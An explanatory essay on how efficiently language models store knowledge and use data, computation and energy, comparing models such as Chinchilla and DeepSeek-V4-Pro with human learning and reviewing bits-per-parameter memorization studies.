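# Will AI systems come to store and reason about information far more efficiently than today's language models?

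## What does efficiency mean for a language model?

A large language model is a neural network, a program made of long chains of simple arithmetic, that takes in text and predicts what comes next. ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini all run on large language models, nearly all of which share one basic design, the transformer. These models are very large. The Chinese developer DeepSeek trained DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a model with 1.6 trillion adjustable numbers released in 2026, on 33 trillion small pieces of text, according to its report *DeepSeek-V4* (2026).

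Critics call today's language models wasteful, and researchers disagree about whether a later system will need far fewer resources. They disagree partly because "efficient" has several meanings. A company that sells answers wants each one to be cheap to produce, while a company that has nearly run out of good text wants a model that learns more from each page. A model can produce cheap answers and still learn little from each page.

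### How a transformer learns and runs

Language models process text in pieces called tokens. A common word is usually one token, and a rare word splits into several. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues, 2020), 16.2 billion words of web text became 22.9 billion tokens, or about 1.4 tokens per word.

The network turns each token into a long list of numbers and passes it through a stack of layers. In each layer, an attention step mixes information from earlier tokens into each list, and a feed-forward step then transforms each list separately. Both steps mostly multiply the lists by large tables of numbers, whose entries are the model's parameters, or weights. After the last layer, the network outputs a probability for every token in its vocabulary, which has about 128,000 entries in DeepSeek-V4.

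Training sets the weights, which start out random. The training program feeds the network a stretch of real text and checks, at each position, what probability the network gave to the token that came next. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability, so it is 0 if the network was certain and right, about 0.7 if it gave the right token one chance in two, and 2.3 if it gave one chance in ten. The average penalty is called the loss. A backward pass through the layers then calculates which way to adjust each weight to reduce the loss slightly, and the program repeats this process across the whole body of text. Nobody enters facts or grammar rules by hand. Any the model has are in its weights because they helped it predict some token. The loss never reaches zero, because even a perfect predictor could not know every next word.

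The weights stay fixed when the model runs. The network processes the prompt and outputs a probability for each possible next token. The software picks one, adds it to the text and runs the network again. An answer of a thousand tokens takes about a thousand runs.

Loss is the standard measure of quality because it changes smoothly and tracks other measures fairly well. In *Beyond Chinchilla-Optimal*, Sardana, Portes and colleagues (2024) trained 47 models of different sizes and found that lower loss correlated closely with higher average scores on a broad set of tests. But loss is an average over all tokens, so a lower loss could come from better recall of facts, better reasoning, or just smoother prose.

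### Counting the arithmetic

The usual unit of cost is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation such as an addition or a multiplication. Two rules of thumb, both in Kaplan and colleagues' paper, cover most of what one needs:

- Training takes about 6 × parameters × tokens FLOP.
- Running takes about 2 × parameters FLOP for each token.

*CWM* (2025), a report on a code-writing model, gives the derivation. When a token passes through the network, each weight takes part in one multiplication and one addition, which makes 2 FLOP per weight. The backward pass takes about twice as much computation, because it calculates the effect of changes in both the weights and the numbers they multiply. That adds 4 FLOP, so training takes 6 FLOP per weight per token.

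DeepMind's 2022 model Chinchilla, for example, has 70 billion parameters and was trained on 1.4 trillion tokens. Multiplying 6 × 70 billion × 1.4 trillion gives about 5.9 × 10²³ FLOP for training. *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues, 2022) estimates the budget at 5.76 × 10²³ FLOP, the same as for Gopher, an older DeepMind model, so the rule is accurate to within a few per cent here. Running Chinchilla takes 2 × 70 billion, or 1.4 × 10¹¹, FLOP per token.

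Both rules leave out the part of attention's computation that grows with the length of the text. For a model with Chinchilla's 80 layers, each 8,192 numbers wide, Kaplan and colleagues' fuller formula shows that this part adds less than 2% at 2,000 tokens but would be about nine times as large as everything else combined at a million. The rule for running a model is therefore a poor guide for very long documents, and developers have worked hard to reduce this computation. DeepSeek estimates that, at a million tokens, its V4-Pro needs 27% as much computation per token as its predecessor V3.2, even though V4-Pro uses more parameters on each token.

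### Dense and mixture-of-experts models

Chinchilla is a dense model, meaning every token passes through every weight. Most of the large models whose weights developers have published recently are mixture-of-experts models, in which each layer holds many small feed-forward networks called experts. A small component called a router scores every expert for each token, sends the token to the few experts with the highest scores, and adds up their outputs, weighted by those scores (*Data Scarcity and Model Sparsity*, 2026). A layer of DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 384 experts, of which 6 process any given token, plus one that processes every token. As a result, only 49 billion of the model's 1.6 trillion parameters are active for each token.

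For such a model, the two rules use the active parameters. The table covers two dense DeepMind models and DeepSeek's two models from 2026, with the last two columns calculated from the rules.

| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Training tokens | FLOP to train | FLOP per token to run |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | 280 billion | 280 billion | 300 billion | 5.0 × 10²³ | 5.6 × 10¹¹ |
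| Chinchilla (2022) | 70 billion | 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 5.9 × 10²³ | 1.4 × 10¹¹ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash (2026) | 284 billion | 13 billion | 32 trillion | 2.5 × 10²⁴ | 2.6 × 10¹⁰ |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 33 trillion | 9.7 × 10²⁴ | 9.8 × 10¹⁰ |

V4-Pro has about 23 times as many weights as Chinchilla and yet, on short texts, needs less arithmetic for each token. It needs more memory, however, because the router may send a token to any expert at any moment, so all the weights have to stay loaded, as *Tying the Loop* (2026) points out. Muse Spark Open, which Meta released in October 2026, has 816 billion parameters, of which 42 billion are active, according to Mint's *Meta wants to challenge China’s AI dominance* (2026). Meta suggests running it at home on two linked Mac Studio computers, each with 512 gigabytes of memory. A dense model with 42 billion parameters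 would do about the same arithmetic per token and fit easily on one of them. Operators also find these models harder to serve, because tokens are spread unevenly over the experts and chips run most efficiently on large regular blocks of numbers. *Transformer-Based Language Models Across Domain Verticals* (2026) describes this as the main tradeoff for developers.

A model's advertised size is therefore misleading. Moonshot, another Chinese company, announced Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters and called it the largest open-weight model in the world, according to Business Standard's *China's Moonshot launches world's largest open AI model, nears US rivals*. That total determines how much memory the model needs, but without the number of active parameters, we can infer very little about how much computation an answer takes.

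### Five ratios

Claims about efficiency nearly always concern one of five ratios, and people often run them together.

- Knowledge per parameter is the amount of factual information a model can recall, divided by its number of weights. Researchers express it in bits per parameter.
- Capability per parameter is how well a model of a given size does on tests of skill, such as reasoning or programming. It decides what can run on a laptop or a phone.
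- Capability per unit of training computation is how good a model one gets for a given number of training FLOP. Most talk of "algorithmic progress" is about this.
- Learning per token of data, or sample efficiency, is how much a model gains from a given amount of text. Comparisons with children, who hear far fewer words than a model reads, belong here.
- Computation or energy per answer is the cost of using the finished model. In FLOP it is roughly twice the active parameters, times the number of tokens the model reads and writes, times the number of attempts. Energy follows only loosely, since moving weights out of memory takes power too.

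DeepSeek's V4-Flash and V4-Pro are a good reason to distinguish knowledge per parameter from capability per parameter. V4-Pro has more than five times as many parameters as V4-Flash. Before fine-tuning, V4-Flash scores 86.9 and V4-Pro 87.5 on BIG-Bench Hard, a set of reasoning problems, while on SimpleQA Verified, which tests recall of obscure facts, they score 30.1 and 55.2. BIG-Bench Hard may understate the difference in reasoning, since V3.2 also scores about 87 and the test may no longer separate strong models. V4-Pro leads by seven points on the competition problems of the MATH benchmark, but the gap in factual recall is much larger. DeepSeek attributes V4-Flash's weaker knowledge to its smaller size, and reports that V4-Flash gets results comparable to V4-Pro's on reasoning tasks when it may write more tokens before it answers. This suggests that more computation per answer can partly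 make up for fewer parameters in reasoning, though DeepSeek does not claim the same for factual recall.

### Gaining on one ratio and losing on another

Developers can use scaling laws to decide how many parameters and how much data to use for a given training budget. A scaling law is a formula, fitted to the results of many training runs, usually small ones, that predicts the loss of a model nobody has trained yet. Kaplan and colleagues found that loss falls smoothly as model size, the amount of training text and training computation grow. Each doubling cuts the loss by about the same proportion, as long as nothing else limits the model. Hoffmann and colleagues fitted such a formula to more than 400 models and concluded that Gopher was far too large for the amount of text it had seen. To test this, they trained Chinchilla on the same budget as Gopher, with a quarter of the parameters and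 more than four times the data. Chinchilla scored 67.6% on MMLU, a collection of exam questions in 57 subjects, compared with Gopher's 60.0%.

This work produced a rule of thumb of about 20 training tokens for every parameter. That ratio gives the lowest loss for a fixed training budget but doesn't account for the model's use after training, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A model that millions of people use may take more computation to run over its lifetime than it took to train.

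Sardana and colleagues count the computation used to run a model as well as to train it. Suppose a developer wants the quality of a 30-billion-parameter model trained the Chinchilla way, and expects users to put 10 trillion tokens through it. By their formula, the developer should instead train a 13.6-billion-parameter model on 2.84 times as much data. By the two rules of thumb, the smaller model takes 0.45 times as much computation for each token it processes and about 1.29 times as much to train. It makes up for the extra training computation once users have put through about 1.6 times as many tokens as the larger model would have needed for training. At 10 trillion tokens, it uses 28% less computation over its lifetime.

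So whether the smaller model is more efficient depends on which ratio we use. It has more capability per parameter and uses less computation per answer. But it gains less capability per unit of training computation, and it learns much less per token of data, since it needs nearly three times as much text to reach the same capability.

The amount of data needed is probably a bit higher than this. Sardana and colleagues trained models on 10 to 10,000 tokens per parameter and found that loss kept falling throughout that range, but that formulas fitted only to ordinary runs overestimated the benefit of extra data. Developers still train small models on extra data because small models are cheap to serve. Meta trained its Llama 2 models on 2 trillion tokens and its Llama 3 models on 15 trillion, far beyond the Chinchilla ratio.

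Allowing repeated attempts also favors smaller models. In *Test-Time Scaling Makes Overtraining Compute-Optimal*, Roberts, Cho and colleagues (2026) compared models when a small one can try a problem several times with the compute a large one uses for a single try. They found that the best choice is a much smaller model trained on much more data than the Chinchilla rule prescribes. A model with 7 billion parameters, for example, can make ten attempts with the compute Chinchilla uses for one. If each attempt at a problem has a 20% chance of success, ten attempts give an 89% chance that at least one is right. However, all the models they fitted had fewer than a billion parameters, so the forecasts for large compute budgets are long extrapolations. Their measure also counts a problem as solved if any attempt succeeds, which is useful only if the user can tell which attempt is right.

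Developers can also make the opposite trade. Kaplan and colleagues found that larger models reach a given loss after training on less text, so a developer who is short of data can compensate by training a larger model, but that model then uses more computation for every answer.

### Why forecasters care

If a new method halves the training computation needed for a given level of performance, a developer with a fixed budget gains as much as if its budget had doubled. Forecasters therefore treat better methods as extra computation and call the improvement a compute-equivalent gain, in this case a factor of two. To forecast when AI will reach some capability, they need to estimate how fast these gains will come and where they will stop.

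*Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) describes two ways that efficiency gains affect who gets which capabilities. If a model costs $100 million to train, and methods and chips together become ten times as efficient, a developer with $10 million can now train that model (the access effect). A developer with $100 million can now train a model that would have cost $1 billion (the performance effect). On this account, cheaper training spreads existing capabilities widely, while the largest investors can keep their lead in new ones.

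MIT's Initiative on the Digital Economy (MIT IDE, 2026) expects the best models' lead to shrink. It argues that each further dollar of training computation buys less improvement than the one before, so models built on modest budgets gradually approach the performance of the best. The disagreement is about how quickly returns diminish and whether a small remaining difference in measured performance still matters in use.

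Greater efficiency will not necessarily reduce spending on AI. Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute, not less* compares AI with water, where greater efficiency has often led people to use more, and with cars, where better fuel economy has mostly saved money. The effect on AI spending depends on how easily AI can replace other things that companies pay for. If it replaces them easily, companies will devote a larger share of their spending to AI as it gets cheaper.

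The five ratios affect these forecasts differently. Getting more capability from each unit of training computation can let the best-funded laboratory first train a given system sooner. Reducing the computation needed per answer may not change that date, but a tenfold reduction would let the same chips run ten times as many copies of the system once it exists.

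## Are present models inefficient compared with people?

Critics who call language models wasteful are usually comparing them with the human brain. Whether they are right depends on which kind of efficiency we measure. People learn to talk and reason from far less text than a model reads, but models seem to hold more facts in fewer connections. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so in a minute it uses about as much energy as a chatbot uses for a typical short answer.

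### Learning from data

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, said in November 2025 that "these models somehow just generalize dramatically worse than people," in Patel's interview *We're moving from the age of scaling to the age of research*. To generalize is to apply what one has learned to new cases. Sutskever compares two students of competitive programming. One practices for 10,000 hours and memorizes every technique, while the other practices for 100 hours and also does well. He expects the second to have the better career and thinks models resemble the first. He thinks this helps explain why models do so well on tests but still make basic mistakes at work, such as reintroducing an earlier bug while fixing another.

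Nobody has a good number for how much worse models generalize than people, but we can estimate how many words a person hears and reads. *Bridging the data gap between children and large language models* (Frank, 2023) gives a soft upper limit of about a million words heard a month. Children who hear little talk get about 100,000 a month. By age 20 that comes to somewhere between 30 million and 200 million words, and regular reading could bring the total to 400 million or more. *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026) cites a similar figure of 350 million words by college age. *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses about 100 million words for a 13-year-old, with a range of 50 to 200 million.

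DeepSeek-V4-Pro was trained on 33 trillion tokens, or about 24 trillion words at 1.4 tokens per word. That is 240,000 times what a 13-year-old has heard, or between 120,000 and 480,000 times across the range. Other open models were trained on similar amounts. Alibaba trained its Qwen3 models on 36 trillion tokens in 119 languages, according to *How Many Bytes Has a BPE Model Seen?* (2026), and *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports 45 trillion tokens, though some of those represent images. According to the Max Planck Institute for Psycholinguistics' *Brains over Bots*, a person learning language at ChatGPT's rate would need 92,000 years. At a million words a month, a person would hear about 1.1 trillion words in that time, and would need about 2 million years to hear V4-Pro's training text.

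These ratios probably overstate the difference in learning ability, because they count the text developers use rather than the text a model needs. GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020, was trained on about 300 billion tokens. V4-Pro was trained on more than a hundred times as many, mostly because more text kept making models better. Children hear no more language than they did in 2020, so the ratio has grown by the same factor. The extra text also gives models things no teenager has, such as a working knowledge of dozens of languages.

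A fairer comparison would choose one skill and measure how much text each learner needed to acquire it. *Reading Without a Reader* does something like this with Pythia, a family of small models whose developers published snapshots from throughout training. In the test, a model has to pick the grammatical sentence from each pair, so guessing scores about 50%. After roughly 230 billion words, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters scored 74% and one with 410 million scored 80%. That is over 2,000 times as many words as a 13-year-old has been exposed to, and the larger model still got one pair in five wrong. But Pythia's developers weren't trying to minimize the amount of training text. Researchers who do try have trained models on about as much text as a child is exposed to, and a later section covers their work.

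There is also some evidence that children learn differently from language models, as well as from less data. Frank (2026), in *Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning*, fitted a formula to parents' reports of which words 1,841 children aged 8 to 36 months could say in English, Norwegian or Japanese. In the formula, the odds that a child says a given word are proportional to the child's age raised to a power, κ. If every hour of listening counted equally, κ would be 1, but Frank's estimates range from 10.6 to 13.3. At a κ of 11, the odds of saying a particular word rise more than sevenfold between 20 and 24 months, compared with 1.2-fold at a κ of 1. A toddler may hear "book" thousands of times before saying it, while a preschooler can pick up "ibex" from one trip to the zoo.

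Frank then trained language models of an older design, GPT-2, on up to 24 million words of speech to children, about as many as a three-year-old has heard. The models' κ stayed close to 1. Since they read the kind of speech that children hear, the choice of words is unlikely to explain the difference. Part of it could come from growing up, because children's memory, processing speed and ability to pronounce words improve a great deal before the age of three, and the formula can't separate these changes from better use of experience. Larger models can learn a new word from a single mention in the prompt, but Frank notes that this ability usually appears only after training on vastly more text than any child receives.

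### Do sight and evolution explain the difference?

Defenders of language models reply that words are a small part of what a child takes in. Children also see and touch the things people talk about, ask questions and try things out. A model has to work out what a cup is from sentences about cups. For this reason, *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases* warns that comparing a model's tokens with a person's may mislead.

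Sensory experience must account for some of the difference in efficiency, but I doubt anyone can say how much. Children born blind still learn to talk, so language doesn't depend on sight in particular. Sutskever adds that a five-year-old has seen a narrow range of things, mostly at home, and can already recognize cars as well as driving requires. More experience of everyday objects such as cups also seems unlikely to explain how a student learns algebra from one textbook.

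The other common reply is that evolution did much of the learning beforehand. Frank's 2023 article describes two versions of this idea. In one, infants are born with some knowledge of objects, agents and events. In the other, the brain's initial wiring only helps them acquire such knowledge quickly. In either version, it is unfair to compare a child with a network whose weights start out random.

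Sutskever accepts this explanation for vision, hearing and movement, which our ancestors needed for hundreds of millions of years. He thinks it works poorly for mathematics and programming, which are too recent for evolution to have prepared us for. If people learn these quickly too, he argues, they probably have a better general method of learning than models do. The size of the genome fits this view. Its roughly 3 billion letters, at 2 bits each, can carry at most 6 billion bits, less than a hundredth of a bit for each of V4-Pro's weights. Evolution could have supplied a good learning method and some useful starting assumptions, but nothing like the contents of a trained model. Such a method would have taken evolution a long time to find, so it may also be hard for engineers to find.

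Geoffrey Hinton, whose research helped establish neural networks, objects that people used to compare how much a university student and an untrained network learn from a little data, even though the student has had two decades of education. He argues that the difference is much smaller when the student and a trained language model get the same new task with a few examples.

That seems right about many short tasks, but it changes the question. A model can learn from a few examples in a prompt because it has already trained on trillions of words, and Sutskever's critics would still have to explain why that training takes so much text. Sutskever also thinks models remain much harder to teach after that training, whereas a teenager learns to drive in about ten hours with no one scoring each attempt. The data comparison therefore favors people by a wide margin, even if the figure of 240,000 is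 a poor measure of it.

### Facts and connections

Hinton's claim about storage is nearly the opposite of Sutskever's. In a 2023 interview with Scott Pelley, quoted in Digital Scholarship, he said that the biggest chatbots had about a trillion connections and the human brain about 100 trillion, yet the chatbot "knows far more than you do." He concluded that the chatbot has a much better way of getting knowledge into its connections. Fortune (2023) reports him saying that GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, knew "hundreds of times more" than any one person. If both comparisons are right, each of its connections would hold tens of thousands of times as much knowledge as a connection in the brain.

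Hinton uses "connections" to mean weights in a model and synapses in a brain, the junctions through which one nerve cell affects another. V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion weights, about a sixtieth of his figure for the number of synapses in the brain. To test his claim, we also need an estimate of how much a person knows.

The psychologist Thomas Landauer used several methods to estimate how much information people remember, and got answers of around a billion bits (*How Much Do People Remember?*, 1986). *How Many Bytes in Human Memory?* (Merkle, 1988) describes one of them. Landauer collected experiments in which people read text, looked at pictures, or listened to words and music, and took a test minutes or days later. The tests were often multiple choice, so even a faint memory would count. He compared their scores with those of people who had never seen the material, converted the difference into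 bits, and divided by the time spent studying. The result was close to 2 bits per second for every kind of material. At that rate, a person awake 16 hours a day for seventy years would store about 3 billion bits, or a few hundred megabytes. Merkle considers the estimate good only to within a factor of ten.

Experiments described in the next section found that small models can hold about 2 bits of factual information per parameter. If V4-Pro holds half as much per parameter, it would hold 1.6 trillion bits in total, more than a thousand times Landauer's estimate of a billion bits for a person. The difference per connection is much larger. A billion bits spread over 100 trillion synapses is a hundred-thousandth of a bit per synapse, so V4-Pro would hold about 100,000 times as much per connection. Hinton's claim would therefore be right, at least for facts, even if Landauer's estimate were a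 hundred times too low.

But a person's facts are only part of what the brain stores. Landauer's method subtracts the score of people who hadn't seen the material, which removes the knowledge of language and of how the world usually works that lets them guess well. He also didn't measure skills, such as riding a bicycle (Merkle's example) or recognizing a friend's walk, which take up synapses but aren't facts. Landauer recognized this limit and titled a later article *An Estimate of How Much People Remember, Not of Underlying Cognitive Capacities* (Landauer, 1988). Hinton's comparison includes all of the brain's connections, even those used for skills such as balance, but only the brain's factual knowledge.

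### How much could a synapse hold?

Neuroscientists have approached the same question by measuring how finely the brain adjusts its synapses. In *Nanoconnectomic upper bound on the variability of synaptic plasticity*, Bartol, Bromer and colleagues (2015) used an electron microscope to look for pairs of synapses between the same two nerve cell branches in slices of rat hippocampus, a region involved in forming memories. Both synapses in a pair have had the same history of signals, so they should be the same size if the brain sets their strength precisely.

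The two synapses in a pair typically differed in size by only about 8%, while sizes across the whole sample varied by a factor of 60. Dividing that range into steps just large enough to tell apart gives about 26 distinct sizes. Since size tracks strength closely, each synapse could store the logarithm of 26 to base 2, or 4.7 bits. The sample was only 17 pairs from three animals. *Information encoded in volumes and areas of dendritic spines is nearly maximal* later used a different method on several mammals' brains and arrived at 1.9 to 3.4 bits.

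For a brain with 100 trillion synapses, these figures imply a capacity of roughly 200 to 500 trillion bits, hundreds of thousands of times Landauer's estimate. V4-Pro's weights would occupy about 26 trillion bits at 16 bits each. The brain's raw capacity is therefore roughly ten times the model's, even though the model probably stores more facts.

Most of that capacity is unlikely to be usable memory. *Structural Synaptic Plasticity Has High Memory Capacity and Can Explain Graded Amnesia* points out that only an ideal observer who could inspect every synapse would recover all those bits. A brain has to retrieve memories through the firing of its cells, without confusing one memory with another. According to *Artificial Stupidity*, synapses also aren't fully independent, so multiplying the bits per synapse by the number of synapses counts some information more than once. Landauer speculated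 that people can recall facts flexibly and creatively because their brains have far more capacity than the facts require.

If he was right, storage that looks wasteful may help with learning. A 13-year-old has about a million synapses for every word heard, while V4-Pro was trained on about 15 words for every weight. Kaplan and colleagues' finding that larger models need less text to reach a given loss supports the same idea, though the brain differs from a transformer in too many other ways to extrapolate their formula to it. Still, Sutskever and Hinton can both be right. The brain may use a great many connections to learn as much as possible from scarce experience, while developers have fitted an enormous amount of text into comparatively few weights.

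### Energy

Google has published the best measurement of how much energy an answer uses. In May 2025 the median text prompt to its Gemini apps used 0.24 watt-hours, according to the technology site IO+. The figure covers the AI chips, the computers around them, idle backup machines and overheads such as cooling. This is 864 joules, enough to run a 20-watt brain for 43 seconds.

Few people could write a useful page in 43 seconds. Someone who took ten minutes would use 12,000 joules of brain energy, about 14 times Gemini's figure. A fair comparison would arguably include the rest of the body, since Google included its cooling systems. A resting adult's whole body uses about 100 watts, so it would reach Gemini's figure in about 9 seconds, compared with 43 for the brain alone.

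The median prompt may be quite easy, though, and nobody outside Google knows how hard it was. Axios' *Google shares how much energy is used for new Gemini AI prompts* (2025) notes that the analysis leaves out requests for images and video. A difficult programming task, in which a model works for hours, would use far more energy. Figures for other companies are less reliable. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has given 0.34 watt-hours for an average ChatGPT query, according to CBS News, which is about what a brain uses in a minute. Peters (2025) mentions an outside estimate, made without internal data, of up to 40 watt-hours for a prompt to GPT-5, or what a brain uses in two hours.

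The energy used per answer is also changing quickly. In *Our approach to energy innovation and AI's environmental footprint*, Google says that the median prompt's energy use fell 33-fold in twelve months while the quality of answers improved. A year earlier, the same comparison would have given about 24 minutes of brain time. Any estimate of energy per answer could soon be too high or too low, because models have come to use less energy per token but also write more tokens on hard problems.

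The brain's clear energy advantage is in training. A brain running at 20 watts uses about 3.5 megawatt-hours in twenty years. By the rule of thumb, V4-Pro took 9.7 × 10²⁴ FLOP to train. An Nvidia H100, a common training chip, can do at most about 1.4 × 10¹² of the usual 16-bit operations per joule. At full speed on such chips, the run would take about 1,900 megawatt-hours, over 500 times the brain's total. Real runs fall well short of full speed. But a developer trains a model once and can then run as many copies as it has chips for, while every person has to learn from the beginning.

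### Computation

Comparing computation is much harder, because the brain doesn't do arithmetic in steps that we can count. Joseph Carlsmith's 2020 report for the foundation Open Philanthropy, *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?*, instead estimates how fast a computer would have to be to do what the brain does, given the right software. His main method is to count the signals that cross the brain's synapses, between 10¹³ and 10¹⁵ each second, and allow 1 to 100 FLOP to reproduce the effect of each one. That gives a range of 10¹³ to 10¹⁷ FLOP per second.

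Carlsmith thinks 10¹⁵ is more likely than not enough, and puts the chance that the task needs more than 10²¹ at under 10%. The range is so wide because neuroscientists don't know which details matter. A simple count of signals will be too low if their exact timing or the chemistry inside each cell matters, and too high if much of the activity is redundant. Sutskever says the first possibility could make human-like learning harder to reproduce.

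If the brain performs 10¹⁵ FLOP per second, it does as much computation in one second as V4-Pro does in writing about 10,000 tokens. A person speaks about three words, or four tokens, a second. V4-Pro needs about 4 × 10¹¹ FLOP to write four tokens. At that rate, the model would use about 2,400 times less computation than the brain, or from 24 to 240,000 times less across Carlsmith's range. However, much of the brain's activity in that second has nothing to do with speech.

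People and present models use surprisingly similar amounts of computation to learn. A brain running at 10¹⁵ FLOP per second would perform 6.3 × 10²³ FLOP in twenty years, and V4-Pro's training took about 15 times that. Across Carlsmith's range of estimates for the brain, the model could have used anywhere from a sixth as much computation as a growing brain to 1,500 times as much. A learner that gets more from each word may do more computation on each word. If so, a model that needed only as much data as a child would not necessarily need little computation to train.

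The table uses V4-Pro as the model, except for energy per answer, where it uses Google's figure for Gemini.

| Measure | Who is ahead | By roughly how much | How firm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Words taken in while learning | People | 120,000 to 480,000 times fewer by age 13 | Firm on direction; the model reads more than it needs, and children also learn from their senses |
| Facts held | Models | 1,000 times more | Rough; assumes 1 bit per parameter |
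| Facts per connection | Models | 100,000 times more | Rough, and ignores everything else synapses do |
| Energy per answer | Models, for long written answers | 43 seconds of brain time per median prompt | Energy well measured in May 2025; difficulty of the task unknown |
| Energy used in learning | People | At least several hundred times less | Fairly firm on direction; the size depends on the chips |
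| Computation while talking | Models | 24 to 240,000 times less | Weak |
| Computation used in learning | Unclear | From 1,500 times less for people to 6 times less for models | Very weak |

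## How much knowledge can a model's weights hold?

The comparison between DeepSeek-V4-Pro and a person assumed that the model stores 1 bit of factual information per parameter. Such rates come from experiments on much smaller models. With enough training, those models store about 2 bits per parameter in most measurements on facts. Two results seem to allow far more, but they mostly agree with that figure once we count bits as well as parameters.

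### Measuring knowledge in bits

Nobody knows how much information a library or a web crawl contains, because the same fact appears in many places and some facts follow from others. Researchers avoid this problem by training models on randomly invented facts. Picking one of n equally likely options takes log₂ n bits, so a university drawn at random from a list of 300 carries 8.2 bits. A model can't work out an invented person's university from anything else, so if it reliably gives the right answer, it must have stored those bits in its weights.

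Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in *Physics of Language Models*, wrote biographies of imaginary people. Each person's gender, birth date, birth city, university, field of study and employer are chosen at random and together carry 47.6 bits. There are 160 million possible names, so in a set of 10 million people, each name adds about 4 bits. The whole set contains about 516 million bits.

They turned these facts into English sentences and trained models on nothing else. They measured how much a model had learned by the probability it gave to the right answer for each fact. A model that gives the right university a probability of 1 has learned all 8.2 bits. If it gives that university a probability of one half, one bit of uncertainty remains, so it has learned 7.2 bits. A model that gives it a probability of 1 in 300 has learned nothing. Words such as "was born in" don't count toward the total. The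 storage rate is the total number of bits learned across all the facts, divided by the number of parameters.

Allen-Zhu and Li tested GPT-2-style models with between 1 million and 500 million parameters. The best models of each size stored between 2 and 2.3 bits per parameter. Depth and width made little difference. Even models without feed-forward layers reached about the same rate, so attention weights can store facts too.

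The models could also use most of what they had stored. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this by training them to answer questions about half of the people and then asking about the other half. This ability depends on varied wording in the training text. Models that saw only one fixed biography of each person could recite it but answered almost no questions about it.

At 2 bits per parameter, a model with 7 billion parameters could hold 14 billion bits. Allen-Zhu and Li believe this is more than the English Wikipedia and all English textbooks contain together. They count about 20 billion words in those texts, but the number of bits is a guess.

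### How often does a model need to see a fact?

Storing 2 bits per parameter requires about 1,000 exposures to each fact. With 100 exposures, the rate falls to about 1 bit. An exposure is one occurrence of the fact in any wording, so a single pass through a large body of text can provide a thousand exposures to the capital of France but perhaps only one or two to the birthplace of a minor official.

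Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found much the same with real facts. They used a table of 10 million companies, with entries such as each company's founding date and legal representative. They defined a model's capacity as the largest number of facts it could learn while getting at least 95% right. For a fixed number of passes through the data, capacity grew in proportion to model size, up to half a billion parameters. Capacity also grew with the number of passes, leveling off at about 1,000 passes. With fewer than about 35 passes, models could hardly reach 95% accuracy on any set of facts.

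Lu and colleagues then estimated that memorizing Wikidata, a public database of about 15 billion facts, would take a model with 1,000 billion parameters trained on every fact 100 times. That is about 67 parameters per fact, not counting those that represent the vocabulary. They extrapolated a straight line from models thousands of times smaller, so the estimate could be well off.

V4-Pro has more parameters than this, but training it on the facts would be a problem. If it takes 20 tokens to state a fact, 100 passes through Wikidata would come to 30 trillion tokens, nearly as many as V4-Pro was trained on in total. A developer could run out of training time for rare facts long before filling the model's capacity.

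Other text in the training data can further reduce how much useful knowledge a model stores. In one experiment, Allen-Zhu and Li took seven-eighths of the training tokens from biographies of 100 million other people, each of whom appeared too rarely for the model to learn. With 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model stored up to 20 times less useful knowledge than it did without these biographies. Even with 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less than with 100 exposures and no added biographies. Adding repetitive text about a few people instead did not reduce the amount stored.

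Allen-Zhu and Li reduced this loss of capacity simply by putting a special marker in front of every useful biography. At 100 exposures, the loss shrank from 20-fold to twofold. The model learned which texts were worth remembering without being told what the marker meant. The researchers suggest that developers could get the same effect by putting a website's name in front of each page.

Lu and colleagues also found that facts learned later tend to overwrite earlier ones, which is another disadvantage for rare facts. For these reasons, 2 bits is closer to a limit on what a model of this kind could know after ideal training. It poorly predicts what a released model knows, which a later section examines.

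Mixture-of-experts models come fairly close to that limit if we count all their parameters. Allen-Zhu and Li tested one with 32 experts per layer that used 8.8% of its parameters on each token. After 1,000 exposures, it stored 1.3 times less per parameter than a dense model, or about 1.5 bits. After 100 exposures, it stored 1.5 times less, or about 0.7 bits. The earlier assumption of 1 bit per parameter for V4-Pro is therefore reasonable, although V4-Pro uses only about 3% of its parameters on each token and the experiment didn't cover models that sparse.

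### Why do other measurements give 0.8 or 3.6 bits?

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured a higher rate, about 3.6 bits per parameter. They trained small models on random sequences of 64 tokens from a vocabulary of 2,048, so each token carried 11 bits and each sequence 704. Random sequences have no patterns to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by memorizing them. They measured memorized information as the number of bits the model's predictions saved in encoding each sequence. As they added more sequences, the total rose and then leveled off at an amount roughly proportional to the model's size.

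Part of the difference from 2 bits probably comes from what each method counts. In Morris and colleagues' experiment, every token is part of the material to be memorized. A model trained on biographies must also learn English sentences and recognize the same fact in many wordings, and neither counts toward its measured capacity. Morris and colleagues also trained their models for much longer, on about 2 billion sequences in total, counting repeats. A model trained on a set just large enough to fill it therefore went through that set tens of thousands of times.

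Results on random sequences also vary with the training and the counting rule. *How Much Can a LoRA Adapter Memorize?* (2026) applies a similar test to adapters, which are small sets of extra weights trained on top of a finished model. The best result was 2.00 bits per parameter, on Qwen2.5-1.5B. This is a lower bound because training lasted at most 16,000 steps, compared with a million in Morris and colleagues' experiment, and because a sequence counted only if the model could encode it in fewer than 704 bits.

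Song and Ye (2026), in *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?*, measured only 0.785 bits per parameter in models with about 5,500 to 21,000 parameters. They needed a storage rate for the tiny models in their study of when a model memorizes arithmetic examples before learning the underlying rule. Each example in the measurement consisted of four random tokens and a random label, and only the label's 6.8 bits counted as stored information.

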